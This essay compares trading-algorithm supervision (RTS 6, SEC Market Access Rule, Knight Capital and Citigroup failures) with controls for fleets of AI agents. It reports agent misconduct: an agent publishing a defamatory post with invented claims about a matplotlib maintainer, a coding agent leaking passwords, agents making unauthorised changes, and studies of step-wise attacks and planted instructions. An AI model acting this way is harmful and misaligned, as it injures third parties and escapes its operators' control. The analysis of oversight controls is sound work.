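# Where algorithmic trading supervision fails as a model for fleets of autonomous AI agents

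## How trading algorithms are supervised and why the rules are proposed for AI agents

Algorithmic trading is the buying and selling of shares, bonds and other financial instruments by computer program. According to Regulation Tomorrow's *ESMA supervisory briefing on algorithmic trading* (2026), EU law counts trading as algorithmic when an algorithm automatically determines individual parameters of an order, but not when the software only routes the order to a market or processes the finished trade. A trading algorithm can send more than a thousand orders in a second, too many for anyone to read before they go out. Regulators therefore base supervision on automatic limits that people set beforehand and on close monitoring while the algorithm runs.

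Since 2024, a few writers and officials have looked to trading for ways to control AI agents, which are language models that carry out tasks by operating other software. One organisation can run hundreds of them at once. The comparison is hard to assess without knowing what each trading control does to an order.

### One order and the controls it meets

An order is an instruction to buy or sell a given quantity of a financial instrument, often with a limit on the price. It goes to a trading venue, which is an exchange or similar market that matches buyers' orders with sellers'. An order's size is usually measured by its notional value, which is price times quantity. If an algorithm places an order for 300 shares at $20 each, the notional value is $6,000.

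The following sequence of controls comes from the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017), known in the industry as RTS 6. Before the order leaves the firm, software compares its price, value and size with ceilings the firm has set in advance, and counts how many messages the firm is sending. These pre-trade controls block any order that fails. Many of the firms covered in the *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (2025), by the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), run these checks on an internal server, so an order that breaches a limit cannot leave the firm's own gateway. The order for 300 shares is within the limits and passes.

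The order waits at the venue for a seller. Meanwhile, the trader in charge of the algorithm and a separate risk function monitor its activity in real time, helped by alerts that must appear within five seconds of the event. A single $6,000 order will not trigger an alert, but it becomes dangerous when repeated. The SEC (2010), the US securities regulator, gave an example when it adopted its own rule on the subject: a faulty algorithm that keeps sending orders of this average size and price at a rate of a thousand a second. If the firm takes two minutes to notice, the algorithm has sent 120,000 orders worth $720 million. Because each order looks harmless on its own, firms also need limits on the total across orders.

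Once somebody decides that the algorithm is broken, the firm can use its kill functionality to immediately cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders, at any or all of the venues it is connected to. It can't cancel an order that the venue has already matched with a seller's. In that case the firm owns 300 shares and can get rid of them only by selling them at whatever price the market then offers.

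After execution, the firm reconciles its trading logs with the records of its venues, brokers and clearing members (the firms that guarantee the settlement of trades). If the firm's log shows 300 shares and the venue's shows 600, the firm does not know its position and cannot reliably apply any limit that depends on it. RTS 6 requires this reconciliation in real time wherever the other parties supply their data in real time. Another system looks for signs of market manipulation, with alerts due by the following day.

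The remaining control is the circuit breaker, which the firm does not operate. This rule halts trading across a whole venue or market when prices move too far, stopping sound algorithms along with faulty ones. RTS 6 requires only that a firm's monitoring system raise an alert when the firm's algorithms trigger a circuit breaker. A companion regulation, RTS 7, sets out the venues' duties.

### The European and American rulebooks

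RTS 6 is one of the technical standards that add detail to MiFID II, the EU's main law on financial markets. The Commission adopted it on 19 July 2016, and it has applied since 3 January 2018. It binds investment firms that trade by algorithm, that let clients send orders to a venue under the firm's own trading code, or that clear other people's trades. Much of it covers what firms must do before and between orders. A firm must test each algorithm that leads to execution in an environment separate from the live one, and a person designated by senior management must then authorise it. The firm must also limit what the algorithm may trade, in what amounts and on how many venues. Once a year, the firm must test whether its systems can cope with twice the highest volume of messages and trades of the previous six months, and write a self-assessment that senior management must approve. A firm that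 buys its software remains fully responsible for meeting these obligations.

RTS 6 is still in force in the EU. In February 2026 the EU's markets authority issued a non-binding briefing to national supervisors, whose practice had diverged on pre-trade controls, governance, testing and outsourcing (ESMA, 2026). The briefing includes some considerations on AI in trading. The UK kept RTS 6 in its own law after leaving the EU. In August 2025 the FCA reported on ten trading firms it had checked against RTS 6. All ten had adequate pre-trade controls, though some had left whole elements of the regulation, such as outsourcing, out of their self-assessments. The FCA has also proposed moving provisions of RTS 7, which covers trading venues, into its own rulebook, with a final policy expected in the first half of 2027, according to A&O Shearman's *UK FCA consults on equity market transparency and considers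 market structure developments*.

The American counterpart is SEC Rule 15c3-5, known as the Market Access Rule, which took effect on 14 January 2011 and is still in force. Brokers had to comply by 14 July 2011. The rule covers brokers and dealers with direct access to an exchange or alternative trading system, whether they trade for themselves or pass on customers' orders. The SEC was mainly worried about "naked" access, in which customers used a broker's market identifier to send orders that no filter had checked. Some brokers relied on the customer's assurance that controls existed. The broker must now have controls that block orders above pre-set credit or capital thresholds, orders that look erroneous and orders in securities the customer may not trade. These controls must be under the broker's "direct and exclusive control", though a narrow exception lets it allocate some of them to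 another registered broker. The broker's chief executive must certify compliance every year.

Most of RTS 6 therefore regulates the algorithm, from its first test to its withdrawal, while the Market Access Rule covers every order as it enters the market, including orders typed by a person.

### Agents, fleets and an accounts department

In *Governing AI Agents*, the legal scholar Kolt (2026) describes agents as systems that can plan and execute complex tasks with only limited human involvement. Jonathan Zittrain, who teaches law and computer science at Harvard, treats "agent" as a matter of degree in the podcast interview *Jonathan Zittrain on Controlling AI Agents* (Zittrain, Frazier and Patja, 2024). A system is more of an agent the more it works out its own steps from a general goal, the more its output causes events outside the chat window, and the longer it keeps running after the person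 who started it has left. An agent fleet is many such agents that one organisation runs at the same time, often on the same underlying model and with few supervisors.

For example, a medium-sized company's accounts department might run 200 agents on one model to handle suppliers' invoices, with three employees in charge of them. An invoice for $6,000 arrives by e-mail. One of the agents opens it, finds the matching purchase order, notices that the supplier has given a new bank account, updates the supplier's record, writes back to confirm and schedules the payment. Each step involves at least one tool call, which is a single request by an agent to an outside system. Tool calls are the closest equivalent to a trading algorithm's orders.

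Some of the agent's tool calls resemble a trading order more closely than others. The payment looks much like the order for 300 shares, and a ceiling on payments would block or allow it in the same way. Changing the supplier's bank account involves no money at the time, but it redirects every later payment to that supplier. The e-mail costs nothing to send, but if the agent attaches the wrong file, one supplier learns what the company pays another.

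### What each proposal would borrow

Zittrain and colleagues begin from the flash crash of May 2010, when US markets fell by more than 5% within minutes and soon recovered. In Zittrain's account, programs went wrong in combination because each had been written without accounting for the others. His main remedy comes from the internet rather than from trading controls. Each packet of data carries a "time to live", a maximum number of hops between routers, after which a router drops it. Similarly, an agent would stop after a set number of steps until a person revived it. In the *Atlantic* article that prompted the interview, Zittrain would allow the limit to be set on actions, time or impact. He also proposes that agents carry a label, like a licence plate, that would let others reach whoever is responsible, and suggests a cap on liability as a reason to adopt it. The label is roughly similar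 to the RTS 6 requirement that a firm be able to trace each order to an algorithm and a trader or client, though Zittrain does not make this comparison himself.

Phil Venables, a former security chief at Goldman Sachs and Google Cloud, made the most literal version of the analogy in May 2026. He mapped the controls of high-frequency trading, the fastest kind of algorithmic trading, onto AI agents one by one. These are the controls described above. His version most needs testing because it treats the controls as a set and offers them for agents in general.

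The Bank of England's interest is narrower, focusing on agents that trade. In *Agents of change*, a speech to central bankers in June 2026, Sarah Breeden, the Bank's deputy governor for financial stability, was concerned that many of these agents might respond to the same trigger in the same way and so amplify a fall in prices (Breeden, 2026). The Bank is experimenting with simulations of such agents, together with the Bank for International Settlements' Innovation Hub and Germany's central bank. Breeden thought this work could explore whether markets need guardrails "analogous to circuit breakers or kill switches" that would limit or stop trading across a market if faulty models caused a meltdown, but she proposed no rule. She also noted that trading firms, for now, mostly use autonomous AI for lower-risk tasks such as research.

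The speech followed a request from the Bank's Financial Policy Committee, which asked the Bank and the FCA for further work on agents in payments and financial markets, according to the Bank of England's *Record of the Financial Policy Committee meeting on 27 March 2026* (2026). Some of the Bank's own advisers already had doubts about the controls it might borrow, even for finance, where those controls are already in use. The Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026) show that in February members discussed whether agents might shorten decision times so much that kill switches and circuit breakers would struggle to keep up. Some also wondered whether a kill switch could accidentally disrupt critical functions.

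Wholesale transfer therefore has less support than the number of names suggests, because only Venables's proposal would apply the whole set of trading controls to agents in an ordinary office. Zittrain uses trading as a warning but looks elsewhere for the remedy. The Bank is considering one family of controls, for agents that would be trading anyway. Others also borrow only the warning. Schneier on Security's *Agentic AI Could Improve Everything or Cascade into Doom* (2025), for example, warns of something like a flash crash among agents of all kinds, well beyond the financial system.

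### The case for the analogy

The case for applying these rules to AI agents is still good, and it starts with speed. Although each agent in the accounts department is slow compared with a trading algorithm, the 200 together would make 144,000 tool calls an hour if each made one every five seconds. Three supervisors who each checked one call a minute would get through 180 an hour. Checking every call at that pace would take 2,400 supervisors, and the agents would no longer save the company any work. Breeden reaches the same conclusion about finance, that relying on a human in the loop for every action an agent takes is unlikely to be realistic.

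Asking for approval more selectively helps less than one might hope, because people stop reading the requests. Zittrain and colleagues joke about a user who grants an app every permission it requests to see a hamster dance. *Useful Is Not Governable*, a Substack essay by meelod, describes the same problem in offices, where a tired employee with a long queue approves whatever comes up because the system is usually right. The essay argues that finance shows where human control can go instead. Nobody can approve every order in a fast market, so people exercise their judgement before and around execution, by setting limits and approving strategies. The essay warns, however, against copying circuit breakers literally.

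Trading controls also appeal to people who supervise language models because a pre-trade check works without anyone knowing why the algorithm sent an order. The check compares the order with a numerical limit and either blocks it or lets it through. RTS 6 requires that some staff understand the algorithms, but the check works whether they do or not. This is valuable when supervising a system that can, as Zittrain puts it, "fail weirdly" after a long run of good behaviour.

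Trading law also clearly holds brokers responsible for controlling the automated trading they give customers access to. When brokers gave customers naked access on the strength of an assurance, the SEC made them install their own controls. A company that runs agents on a model it has bought, and trusts the seller's word that the model is safe, is in much the same position as those brokers. There seems to be little reason to give a company with 200 agents more latitude, at least where its agents can do comparable damage.

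The two settings share a problem, but whether they can share a solution depends on what the controls need in order to work. The preamble to RTS 6 states one of these needs, which is that a firm can withdraw orders effectively only if it always knows which algorithm, trader or client is responsible for each of them. Most of the others go unmentioned because markets already meet them. An order's quantity, multiplied by a price, gives its size in money. The order reaches the venue through a connection that the firm or its broker controls. It often waits there before it executes, and until then the firm can cancel it. In the accounts department, the company can likewise cancel a payment that an agent has scheduled for a later day, but it cannot recall the e-mail that the agent has sent.

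Whether each control can transfer therefore depends on whether an agent fleet has what the control presupposes. If it does, the control can transfer more or less unchanged. If it does not, somebody has to either build the missing piece, an expense that did not arise under the trading rules, or find a different control.

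## Pre-set money limits: an order has a size, an agent's action does not

Article 15 of the European Commission's RTS 6 lists the checks a firm must run on an order before sending it to a venue. A price collar blocks or cancels an order whose price falls outside a set range, which must differ between instruments. A maximum order value caps the order's notional value, and a maximum order volume caps the number of shares or contracts. Each check misses mistakes that another catches. The SEC gives the example of someone who means to buy 2,000 shares at $2 but enters 2 shares at $2,000. Both orders are worth $4,000, so a cap on value treats them the same, but a price collar blocks the mistaken one because its price is a thousand times too high.

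Suppose a trading desk has a $5m cap on any single order and a $20m cap on all its orders together. Its algorithm tries to buy 200,000 shares at $40. The software multiplies the two numbers, gets $8m and blocks the order. The algorithm then sends orders for 75,000 shares at the same price. Each is worth $3m and passes the single-order cap. After six orders, the desk has used $18m of its $20m. The seventh would take the total to $21m, so the software blocks it, although it is identical to the previous six.

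Article 15 requires a firm to base its market and credit risk limits, such as the $20m, on its capital, clearing arrangements, strategy, risk tolerance and experience, including how long it has traded by algorithm and how far it relies on outside vendors. It must adjust these limits as prices and liquidity change, since the same order moves prices more in a thin market than in a busy one. Where appropriate, it must also control its exposure by client, instrument, trader or desk, or across the whole firm. If it still wants to send an order the software has blocked, the risk management function has to verify the request and a designated person has to authorise it, for that trade only.

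The credit and capital thresholds of the Market Access Rule use the same calculation. A broker sets a credit threshold for each customer and a capital threshold for its own trading. One respondent to the SEC's consultation on the rule suggested counting only executed orders. The SEC refused, because an algorithm can build up exposure very quickly, but it allowed brokers to discount open orders by the likelihood that they will execute. A broker whose customer typically has a third of its orders executed could therefore count a $3m order as $1m, as long as the broker keeps checking that the estimate holds. A broker may also divide a limit between venues, such as by splitting $1m into five limits of $200,000. If the customer then leaves one of those limits unused, the broker can't raise another to compensate.

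### Limits that failed at Knight Capital and Citigroup

A money limit is only useful if software enforces it. According to the SEC's *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013), the US broker Knight Capital had a $2m limit on the account where its unwanted trades piled up on 1 August 2012. Over 45 minutes, a faulty order router turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million executions. Knight had never connected the $2m limit to anything that could block an order, so the router kept sending orders. Knight ended up with about $3.5bn of unwanted shares and about $3.15bn of short positions (shares it had sold without owning), and lost more than $460m.

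Citigroup had limits that blocked orders. The FCA's *Final Notice* (2024) describes how, on 2 May 2022, a trader in London who meant to sell $58m of shares typed the value into the field for the number of index units, which created $444bn of orders in 349 stocks. Hard limits, which a trader cannot override, stopped $248bn of them at once. The $2bn ceiling on each order was too high to be effective, because the average order was only about $1.3bn. The desk had no ceiling on the whole basket, although Citigroup's New York desk had had one since 2013. The trader overrode every warning that could be overridden, in a pop-up that listed 711 messages but showed only the first 18. Other controls then suspended most of the remaining orders, but Citigroup sold $1.4bn of shares before the trader cancelled the rest, and it lost $48m.

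Firms also have to decide how high to set a money limit. FINRA, the body through which US brokers regulate themselves, still finds brokers whose thresholds are unreasonable for their business or who cannot document why they chose them, according to its *Market Access Rule*. But firms can find and fix these failures. After the event, regulators could identify the missing check: at Knight, a $2m limit that blocked orders, and at Citigroup, a ceiling on the whole basket. Both fixes are possible because orders share a unit, the firm knows their size before sending them, and their sizes can be added together.

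A firm knows an order's notional value in advance, but not how much it will lose. Knight lost about 7% of the $6.65bn in its unwanted positions, and nobody could have known that percentage beforehand. Still, notional value usually bears some relation to the possible loss. Someone who buys $6,000 of shares outright can lose at most $6,000, although some options have no such ceiling. It would therefore be unfair to demand that a company know how much harm an agent's action will do, when a measure as good as notional value would be enough.

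### Comparing a deleted table, an e-mail and 10,000 file reads

Suppose three agents are working in the accounts department one afternoon. One deletes a table of 3,000 supplier records. Another emails a supplier the wrong attachment, which discloses the home addresses of 40 employees. A third reads 10,000 old invoices to look for duplicates and does no harm.

If the company counts tool calls, the third agent's work is 10,000 times as large as either of the others. If it counts affected records, the deletion is 75 times as large as the e-mail, but the company can restore the table from last night's backup and has no way to take back the addresses sent to the supplier. If it counts money, the deletion might cost $500 of a technician's time, and the cost of the e-mail depends on what the supplier does with the addresses.

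Even file reads differ in how much harm they can do. *A missing config file triggered an AI agent to leak passwords* (Udinmwen, 2026) describes a coding agent that could not find its configuration file during a routine code review. It instead collected environment variables, settings that often include credentials, and leaked live passwords. A limit of 10,000 reads an hour would stop an agent checking invoices long before it stopped this one.

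Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, treat the missing unit as a mathematical problem. Both work in the Federal Reserve system, though they write for themselves, and they describe the paper as preliminary and its numbers as illustrative. They represent the harm from one episode of an agent's work as a vector, a list of numbers with one entry for each kind of harm:

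X = (X₁, X₂, …, X_d)

The company that runs the agents chooses the vector's entries, which in the paper's main example are dollars lost, an index of data exposure and an index of compliance breaches. If the data index counted the people affected, the deletion above would be (500, 0, 0), the e-mail (0, 40, 1) and the file reads (0, 0, 0). The file reads are the smallest, since none of their entries is larger than the matching entry in the other two vectors. But the deletion is larger than the e-mail in dollars and smaller in the other entries, so the vectors alone don't provide the ranking that a cap on total size needs.

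The company could measure every harm in dollars by setting exchange rates, so many dollars for each exposed person and so many for each breach. Nagaraj and Lee argue that no such rate is defensible, and that fixing one "hides a value judgement inside a constant". Exchange rates would also let one kind of harm use any room that the others leave under a total cap, which the company may not want. If it valued each exposed person at $1,000 and capped the fleet's total harm at $1m a day, the agents could expose the data of 1,000 people without exceeding the cap on a day when nothing else went wrong. Sharing a limit in this way suits a trading desk, which has little reason to care whether it used its $20m on bank shares or oil shares. For harms that a company wants to rule out altogether, Nagaraj and Lee insist on distinguishing "not for sale" from "very expensive".

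Setting a separate ceiling for each kind of harm would avoid the need for exchange rates between them. In one of the paper's simulations, the firm tolerates bad-case harm of up to $2,500 in the financial entry and up to 6 points in each of the other two. This seems the better design, but it replaces one problem of units with three. Someone still has to decide whether a payroll file scores 6 points or 60, and whether a list of office telephone numbers scores any. Nagaraj and Lee leave open how to estimate such quantities from records of real deployments, which they call the hard, unsolved problem.

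### Knowing the size before the act

A firm can calculate an order's size in money from the price and quantity fields in the message. If the price is missing, the firm can use the price of the latest trade.

Some tool calls have something close to an order's size. An instruction to delete every supplier inactive since 2020 doesn't include the number of rows it will remove, but software can count the matching rows first and hold the call back if there are more than 50. The count is useful and easy to get, but it doesn't show whether a backup exists or whether the auditors will ask for those rows next month, and these facts determine most of the damage. An e-mail is harder to size because the harm depends on the combination of attachment and recipient. For example, a price list that is routine to send to the purchasing manager would be a leak if it went to a supplier.

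*SEAM* (2026) tests agents that operate a computer through its screen on tasks whose harm becomes apparent only when information from several pages is combined. When the researchers added one sentence describing the hazard to the user's instruction and left the pages unchanged, the general-purpose models' rate of harmful actions fell to between 1.1% and 22%. The researchers conclude that these models have the safety knowledge but fail to piece together the hazard from what is on the screen. Two models built for computer use mostly ignored the sentence and still took the harmful action in 71.6% and 50.7% of cases. Proprietary models caused harm far less often but left much of the harmless work undone.

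The study tested agents, not the software that might check them. Still, a check that sees only the last tool call has less information than the agents did, since they had visited all the pages. The company could ask a second model to estimate the harm from the whole history, which might catch a good deal of it, but the second model can miss the same connection as the first. Checking an order's size doesn't carry this risk, because any program that multiplies 200,000 by $40 gets $8m.

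### Harmless actions that do damage together

Suppose one agent deletes the supplier table while a backup exists, and another, asked to free up storage, deletes the backup while the table exists. Either deletion alone does little harm. If both happen on the same afternoon, the company loses its supplier records, but a running total of the two small harms would still be close to zero.

Attackers can pursue a harmful goal through a series of steps that each look legitimate. *AgentHazard* (2026) tests agents against such attacks, which succeeded 73.63% of the time with the model Qwen3-Coder running inside the coding tool Claude Code. The test sequences were designed to cause harm, so the figure doesn't measure how often ordinary office work goes wrong this way. It does suggest that checking each step separately, as an order cap checks each order, gives weak protection against an attacker who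 knows how the steps are checked.

Orders don't add up perfectly either. If a desk buys $3m of a share and then sells $3m of it, a limit on gross value counts $6m, although the desk is left with no shares. A purchase of one company's shares can also offset some of the risk in another position. The total is then too high, so the software blocks an order it could have let through and the firm loses some business. The main exception is a very large position, where the total can understate the risk because the firm may be unable to sell without pushing the price down. The duty to adjust limits for liquidity covers that case. For the agents that deleted the table and its backup, the total is too low, so the limit lets through harm it was meant to prevent. The company could add a rule against deleting a table and its backup on the same day, but only once somebody had thought of that combination.

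### A post that attacked a volunteer's reputation

Scott Shambaugh is a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, a Python charting library. In February 2026 he closed a code change that an agent had submitted under the name MJ Rathbun, because the project requires a human who understands any new code to be involved. As he recounts in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (The Shamblog, 2026), the agent then looked through his past contributions, searched the internet for his personal information and published a blog post that accused him of prejudice and insecurity and presented invented details as facts.

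The agent's operator later came forward anonymously and denied ordering or reviewing the post. The operator described supervising the agent mostly through five-to-ten-word replies, and kept it running for six days after the post. Nobody can verify this account. In a follow-up on The Shamblog, Shambaugh puts the odds at 75% that the agent acted on its own, 20% that the operator directed it, and 5% that a human was posing as an AI. This uncertainty matters a great deal for judging the agent but much less for judging money limits, which would apply to the post in the same way whoever had the idea.

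A money limit would not have stopped the post, because publishing it cost little or nothing. The operator had told the agent to blog often, so posting was part of its job. A check could have measured the post's length, about 1,100 words, but a post of the same length explaining a bug fix would have done no harm.

No one could have worked out the damage in advance, either. Shambaugh wrote that he could handle a blog post, but he was more worried that a future employer might ask a chatbot to review his application and be told that he was a prejudiced hypocrite. Other people's actions added to the harm. Media coverage of the incident included AI-invented quotations attributed to him, according to the Casualty Actuarial Society's *The STEM hero at the front lines of the AI revolution*. The agent later published an apology, but the original post stayed online, and the apology did not obviously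 restore Shambaugh's reputation the way an equal and opposite trade brings a trading position back to zero.

### An expected-harm formula

If a company can't know the size of each action, it might still estimate how much harm to expect on average. Banks do this for loans. They multiply the probability that a borrower defaults by the share of the debt they would lose and by the amount outstanding at the time. Nagaraj and Lee adapt the calculation to agents:

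EH = PHA × SGH × BR

EH is expected harm, and the equation is an approximation. PHA is the probability that the agent takes at least one harmful action during an episode, which is one bounded piece of work, such as a customer session. SGH is the severity of the harm if it occurs, calculated as the magnitude of the harm multiplied by the share that the company fails to recover. It is lower when the company is likely to notice the harm in time and able to repair it. BR is the blast radius, meaning the records, accounts, systems or money that the action can reach. It replaces the amount outstanding on a loan.

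To find PHA, the paper starts from the chance h that any one step is harmful. A step here means a consequential tool call, one that could do harm. If h stays the same throughout, the agent gets through T steps without harm with probability (1 − h)^T, and therefore

PHA = 1 − (1 − h)^T

Suppose an agent takes a harmful action once in a thousand steps on average (h = 0.001). The probability that it takes at least one harmful action (PHA) is 1.2% over 12 steps, the length of an episode in the paper's main simulation, and 63% over 1,000 steps. An agent that looks reliable on short tasks can therefore be more likely than not to do something harmful in a long one, even though its rate of harmful actions per step is the same.

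Nagaraj and Lee also write that, when h is small, doubling T more than doubles this probability. Their formula gives less than double. Going from 12 steps to 24 raises PHA from 1.19% to 2.37%, just short of double, and going from 1,000 to 2,000 raises it only from 63% to 86%. If q is the chance of getting through T steps safely, the chance of harm is 1 − q for T steps and 1 − q² for twice as many. The second is the first multiplied by 1 + q, which is less than 2 whenever h is above zero. The expected number of harmful actions, h × T, does double. Risk could rise faster than the number of steps if h increased during a long run, for instance because an early mistake caused later ones, but the formula holds h fixed.

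Estimating the three factors separately and then multiplying their averages can also understate expected harm, because an attacker who plants instructions in an agent's input can make harmful actions more likely, delay their detection and widen the agent's access all at once. In the paper's simulation, an attack occurs in 3% of episodes. It raises the chance of a financially harmful action at each step from 0.4% to 18%, cuts the recoverable share of the harm from 85% to 25%, and multiplies the blast radius by 2.5. Over 12 steps, the chance of at least one such action (PHA) rises from about 5% to 91%. Together, the three changes make expected harm roughly 240 times as large as in a normal episode, for harm of the same magnitude. Multiplying the average factors gave an expected financial loss of $838 per episode, but the true average was $1,775. Nagaraj and Lee chose the parameters to display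 the effect, so these figures illustrate how large the error can be but don't estimate it for any real fleet.

The formula helps a company compare ways of running a fleet. For example, halving the number of accounts an agent can reach halves the expected harm, other things being equal, and better backups reduce severity. But the formula doesn't provide the missing common unit, because it gives expected harm for only one entry of the vector at a time. The accounts department would need separate figures for dollars, exposed data and compliance breaches, and still could not add them. The formula also gives an average for an episode, whereas a pre-trade check has to allow or block a particular call.

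### Pricing harm through fines, settlements and insurance

Regulators already fine companies for losing customers' data, courts award damages for libel, and insurers sell cover against many such harms. If an exposed record or a false accusation can be priced afterwards, a company could presumably estimate the price beforehand and include it in its limits. The estimates would involve value judgements, but so do court awards, and a rough estimate may be better than none.

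This is a good argument for putting a budget on harm, but the fines that could serve as prices are poor measures of the harm. Knight lost more than $460m, and the SEC (2013) announced that the firm had agreed to pay a $12m penalty. Citigroup lost about a tenth as much, but Britain's two financial regulators fined it £27.8m and £33.9m (FCA, 2024), which together exceeded its loss. Differences in national practice explain some of the gap. But the FCA's fine would have been £39.7m if Citigroup had not settled, and settling did not change the harm to the market. The fines penalised failures of control, and anyone who used them to estimate the price of a disorderly market would get very different answers from the two cases.

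Insurance has a sounder basis, because an insurer can average over many events, but the average still doesn't distinguish a harmful action from a harmless one. Suppose that one e-mail in 100,000 discloses private data, and that each disclosure costs the company $50,000. The expected cost of an e-mail is then 50 cents. If the company's software counts that amount against a limit of $1,000 a day, the agents can send 2,000 e-mails a day. The limit then only caps the number of e-mails, and one that discloses private data is as likely to pass as any other. For agents, even the averages are uncertain. The Casualty Actuarial Society, whose members set insurance prices, calls the questions that agents raise "uncharted waters for actuaries".

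Fines, settlements and premiums also measure the company's loss, which can be far smaller than the victim's. Shambaugh doesn't know who ran the agent that wrote the post attacking him. An anonymous operator with little prospect of being sued could honestly enter a price close to zero for that post, and a limit based on that price would have allowed any number of them. A large, well-known company would enter a higher price for the same post. The price therefore depends as much on how easy the operator is to find as on the damage.

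Money limits still work when an agent's action is a payment. Suppose the accounts department caps each payment at $10,000 and the fleet's total payments at $200,000 a day. Software can add up payments just as it adds up orders, and it would let an agent pay a $6,000 invoice. It would also let the agent change the supplier's bank details, because that change counts as $0 under both caps. To control such changes, the company would need to limit which records an agent may change, or how many, and neither limit requires a price.

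## Limits that need no money value: steps, spending, permissions and impact

Trading firms already use limits that don't depend on what an order is worth. Several controls in the European Commission's RTS 6 count events or forbid certain trades outright. These controls look like the most promising part of the regime for AI agents, because they seem to avoid having to measure an action's size.

### Trading limits that count or forbid

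Article 15 requires a cap on messages, which are requests to submit, change or cancel an order. A faulty algorithm can flood a venue with changes and cancellations without buying a share, and a cap on order value would not stop it.

The same article requires a throttle on repeated execution. Software counts how many times a trading strategy has run and, after a pre-set number of repeats, disables the system until a designated member of staff re-enables it. The throttle works without anyone having to notice a problem or estimate a loss. During the fault at Knight Capital, the router made nearly 19,000 executions per customer order on average. Even a generous ceiling of 1,000 per order would have prevented most of them.

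Other rules forbid trades whatever their size. If a trader lacks permission to trade an instrument, the firm must automatically block or cancel any order the trader places for it. A firm that gives clients direct access to a venue must do the same for their orders. Article 8 also requires the firm to set limits before it deploys an algorithm. These cover the number of instruments and venues, the number and value of orders, and the positions the algorithm may build up. Under the preamble, the limits should be "cautious" and monitoring should be closer, even if the algorithm has already run successfully on another venue. A firm might start with the shares of five companies, one venue and 200 orders a day.

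In trading, however, limits on the number of orders work alongside money limits. If the firm also caps each order at $5m, 200 orders can't exceed $1bn. The count limits the money at stake only because another control limits the size of each order. If a company limits its agents to 200 actions but doesn't limit how much each action can do, it hasn't limited their total impact.

### Counting an agent's steps

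*AI Agents Should be Regulated Based on the Extent of Their Autonomous Operations* (Osogami, 2025) proposes limiting how many actions an agent may take in a row before a human steps in. Osogami, a researcher at IBM, is mainly concerned with global catastrophes. Existing rules often use the amount of computing power used to train a model to estimate how dangerous it is, but this misses abilities that an agent gains by computing for longer while it works.

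Under the proposal, an agent may take T consecutive actions once there is enough evidence that every sequence of T − 1 actions carries very low risk. A company with good evidence about sequences of ten actions could move to eleven. Only actions that affect the outside world, such as calls to other software, need to count, so an agent could reason without limit. The company would give a regulator the list of permitted actions, the limit and the evidence for it.

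This reasoning assumes that each action is harmless on its own in normal circumstances, because designers can recognise harmful actions and leave them out. The assumption fails for the accounts department, where an agent can leak data with one e-mail and destroy the supplier records with two deletions. Any cap high enough to let an agent finish an invoice also allows both. Osogami would answer that an agent with such open-ended actions is not yet fit for deployment. That answer is consistent, but it rules out much of what companies want agents for.

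The evidence would also be hard to collect. With 20 possible actions, there are more than 10 trillion different sequences of ten, even before counting the different records or recipients each action could involve. A company can test only a tiny sample, which will cover unusual sequences least. Osogami's claim about length is more modest, and I think it survives this objection. Allowing longer sequences gives the agent more dangerous ones to choose from, even though a longer sequence isn't necessarily riskier.

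Osogami would cap the total number of actions taken by agents working together. The 200 accounts agents together make 40 tool calls a second, so they would reach a joint cap of 1,000 calls in 25 seconds, while a separate cap of 1,000 for each agent would allow 200,000 calls in total. Osogami has no solution for agents whose actions combine by chance, as the two deletions did.

Companies already use short step limits. *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025), a study of agents in commercial use, found that 68% of 60 deployed agents ran for fewer than 10 steps before a human intervened, and 47% for fewer than 5.

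The developers' reasons were waiting time, the complexity of the problem and the unpredictability of the agent's plans. These figures probably understate current practice, since agents' abilities have grown rapidly since late 2024, particularly in software engineering (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, 2026).

A low step limit does not keep an agent within its instructions. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) tested 11 models on 201 office tasks involving e-mail, calendars and support tickets, and capped each run at 16 steps. In 15.2% of the 2,211 runs, the agent still made a change that the user had not authorised.

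Step limits also fail when developers put them in the wrong place. Hou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Do Not Stop*, searched the code of 6,549 agent projects for loops that could repeat without an effective limit, and confirmed 68 in 47 projects. Popular software for building agents comes with step caps, but developers can omit them or attach them to only part of a process. A cap of ten turns on one agent achieves little if another program can keep restarting that agent. The study covers only loops visible in the code, so it doesn't show how common the problem is in practice. In 65 of the 68 cases, the likely damage was a large model bill and an overloaded model that couldn't serve other users, so a working cap would mostly save money and computing capacity.

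Stopping an agent partway through a task can also cause harm. *Online Video Agent Harness for Long Video Understanding* (2026) gave agents up to 125 steps to answer questions chosen because they tended to cause loops. Of 217 runs, 32 ended without an answer, 29 of them because the agent had used up its budget. When the software warned agents that their budget was running low, every run produced an answer, and accuracy rose from 35.0% to 43.8%. An unanswered video question does no damage, but an accounts agent that changes a supplier's bank details and stops before writing to confirm them may leave an error that nobody catches.

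### Spending caps and rate limits

Several payment providers now offer spending caps for agents. Circle, which issues the digital dollar USDC, requires customers who set a spending limit for an agent's wallet to cap spending per transaction, day, week and month. When an agent authorises another program to withdraw tokens, Circle immediately counts the full amount against these caps. RTS 6 similarly requires firms to count orders towards their limits as soon as they send them.

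Other providers set their caps very low. Fireblocks' *x402 agent spending controls* gives an example that caps each payment at 1 USDC or less and adds an hourly or daily ceiling. It warns that an account without such rules pays whatever the merchant quotes. Dakota limits each transaction in its test environment to $2 by default. Agents that buy online services through Stripe Projects have a default cap of $100 a month per provider, according to sysdesign-wiki's summary of a Cloudflare post. An agent that signs up with ten providers could spend $1,000 a month without exceeding the cap for any of them.

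Spending caps limit only one kind of harm, the loss of money from the account. PYMNTS's *AI Agents Put Corporate Card Spending Rules to the Test* (2026) points out that an agent can stay within a corporate card's limit and still exceed its purchasing authority. If a company allows $500 for printer paper and the agent spends $400 on a software subscription, the purchase is within the limit but the company has bought the wrong thing. According to PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026), the bank may be unable to help because it may see what an agent spent but not what the customer authorised. Circle tells customers to combine its spending limits with a list of approved contracts (programs that handle digital money), because the limits don't restrict which contracts an agent calls.

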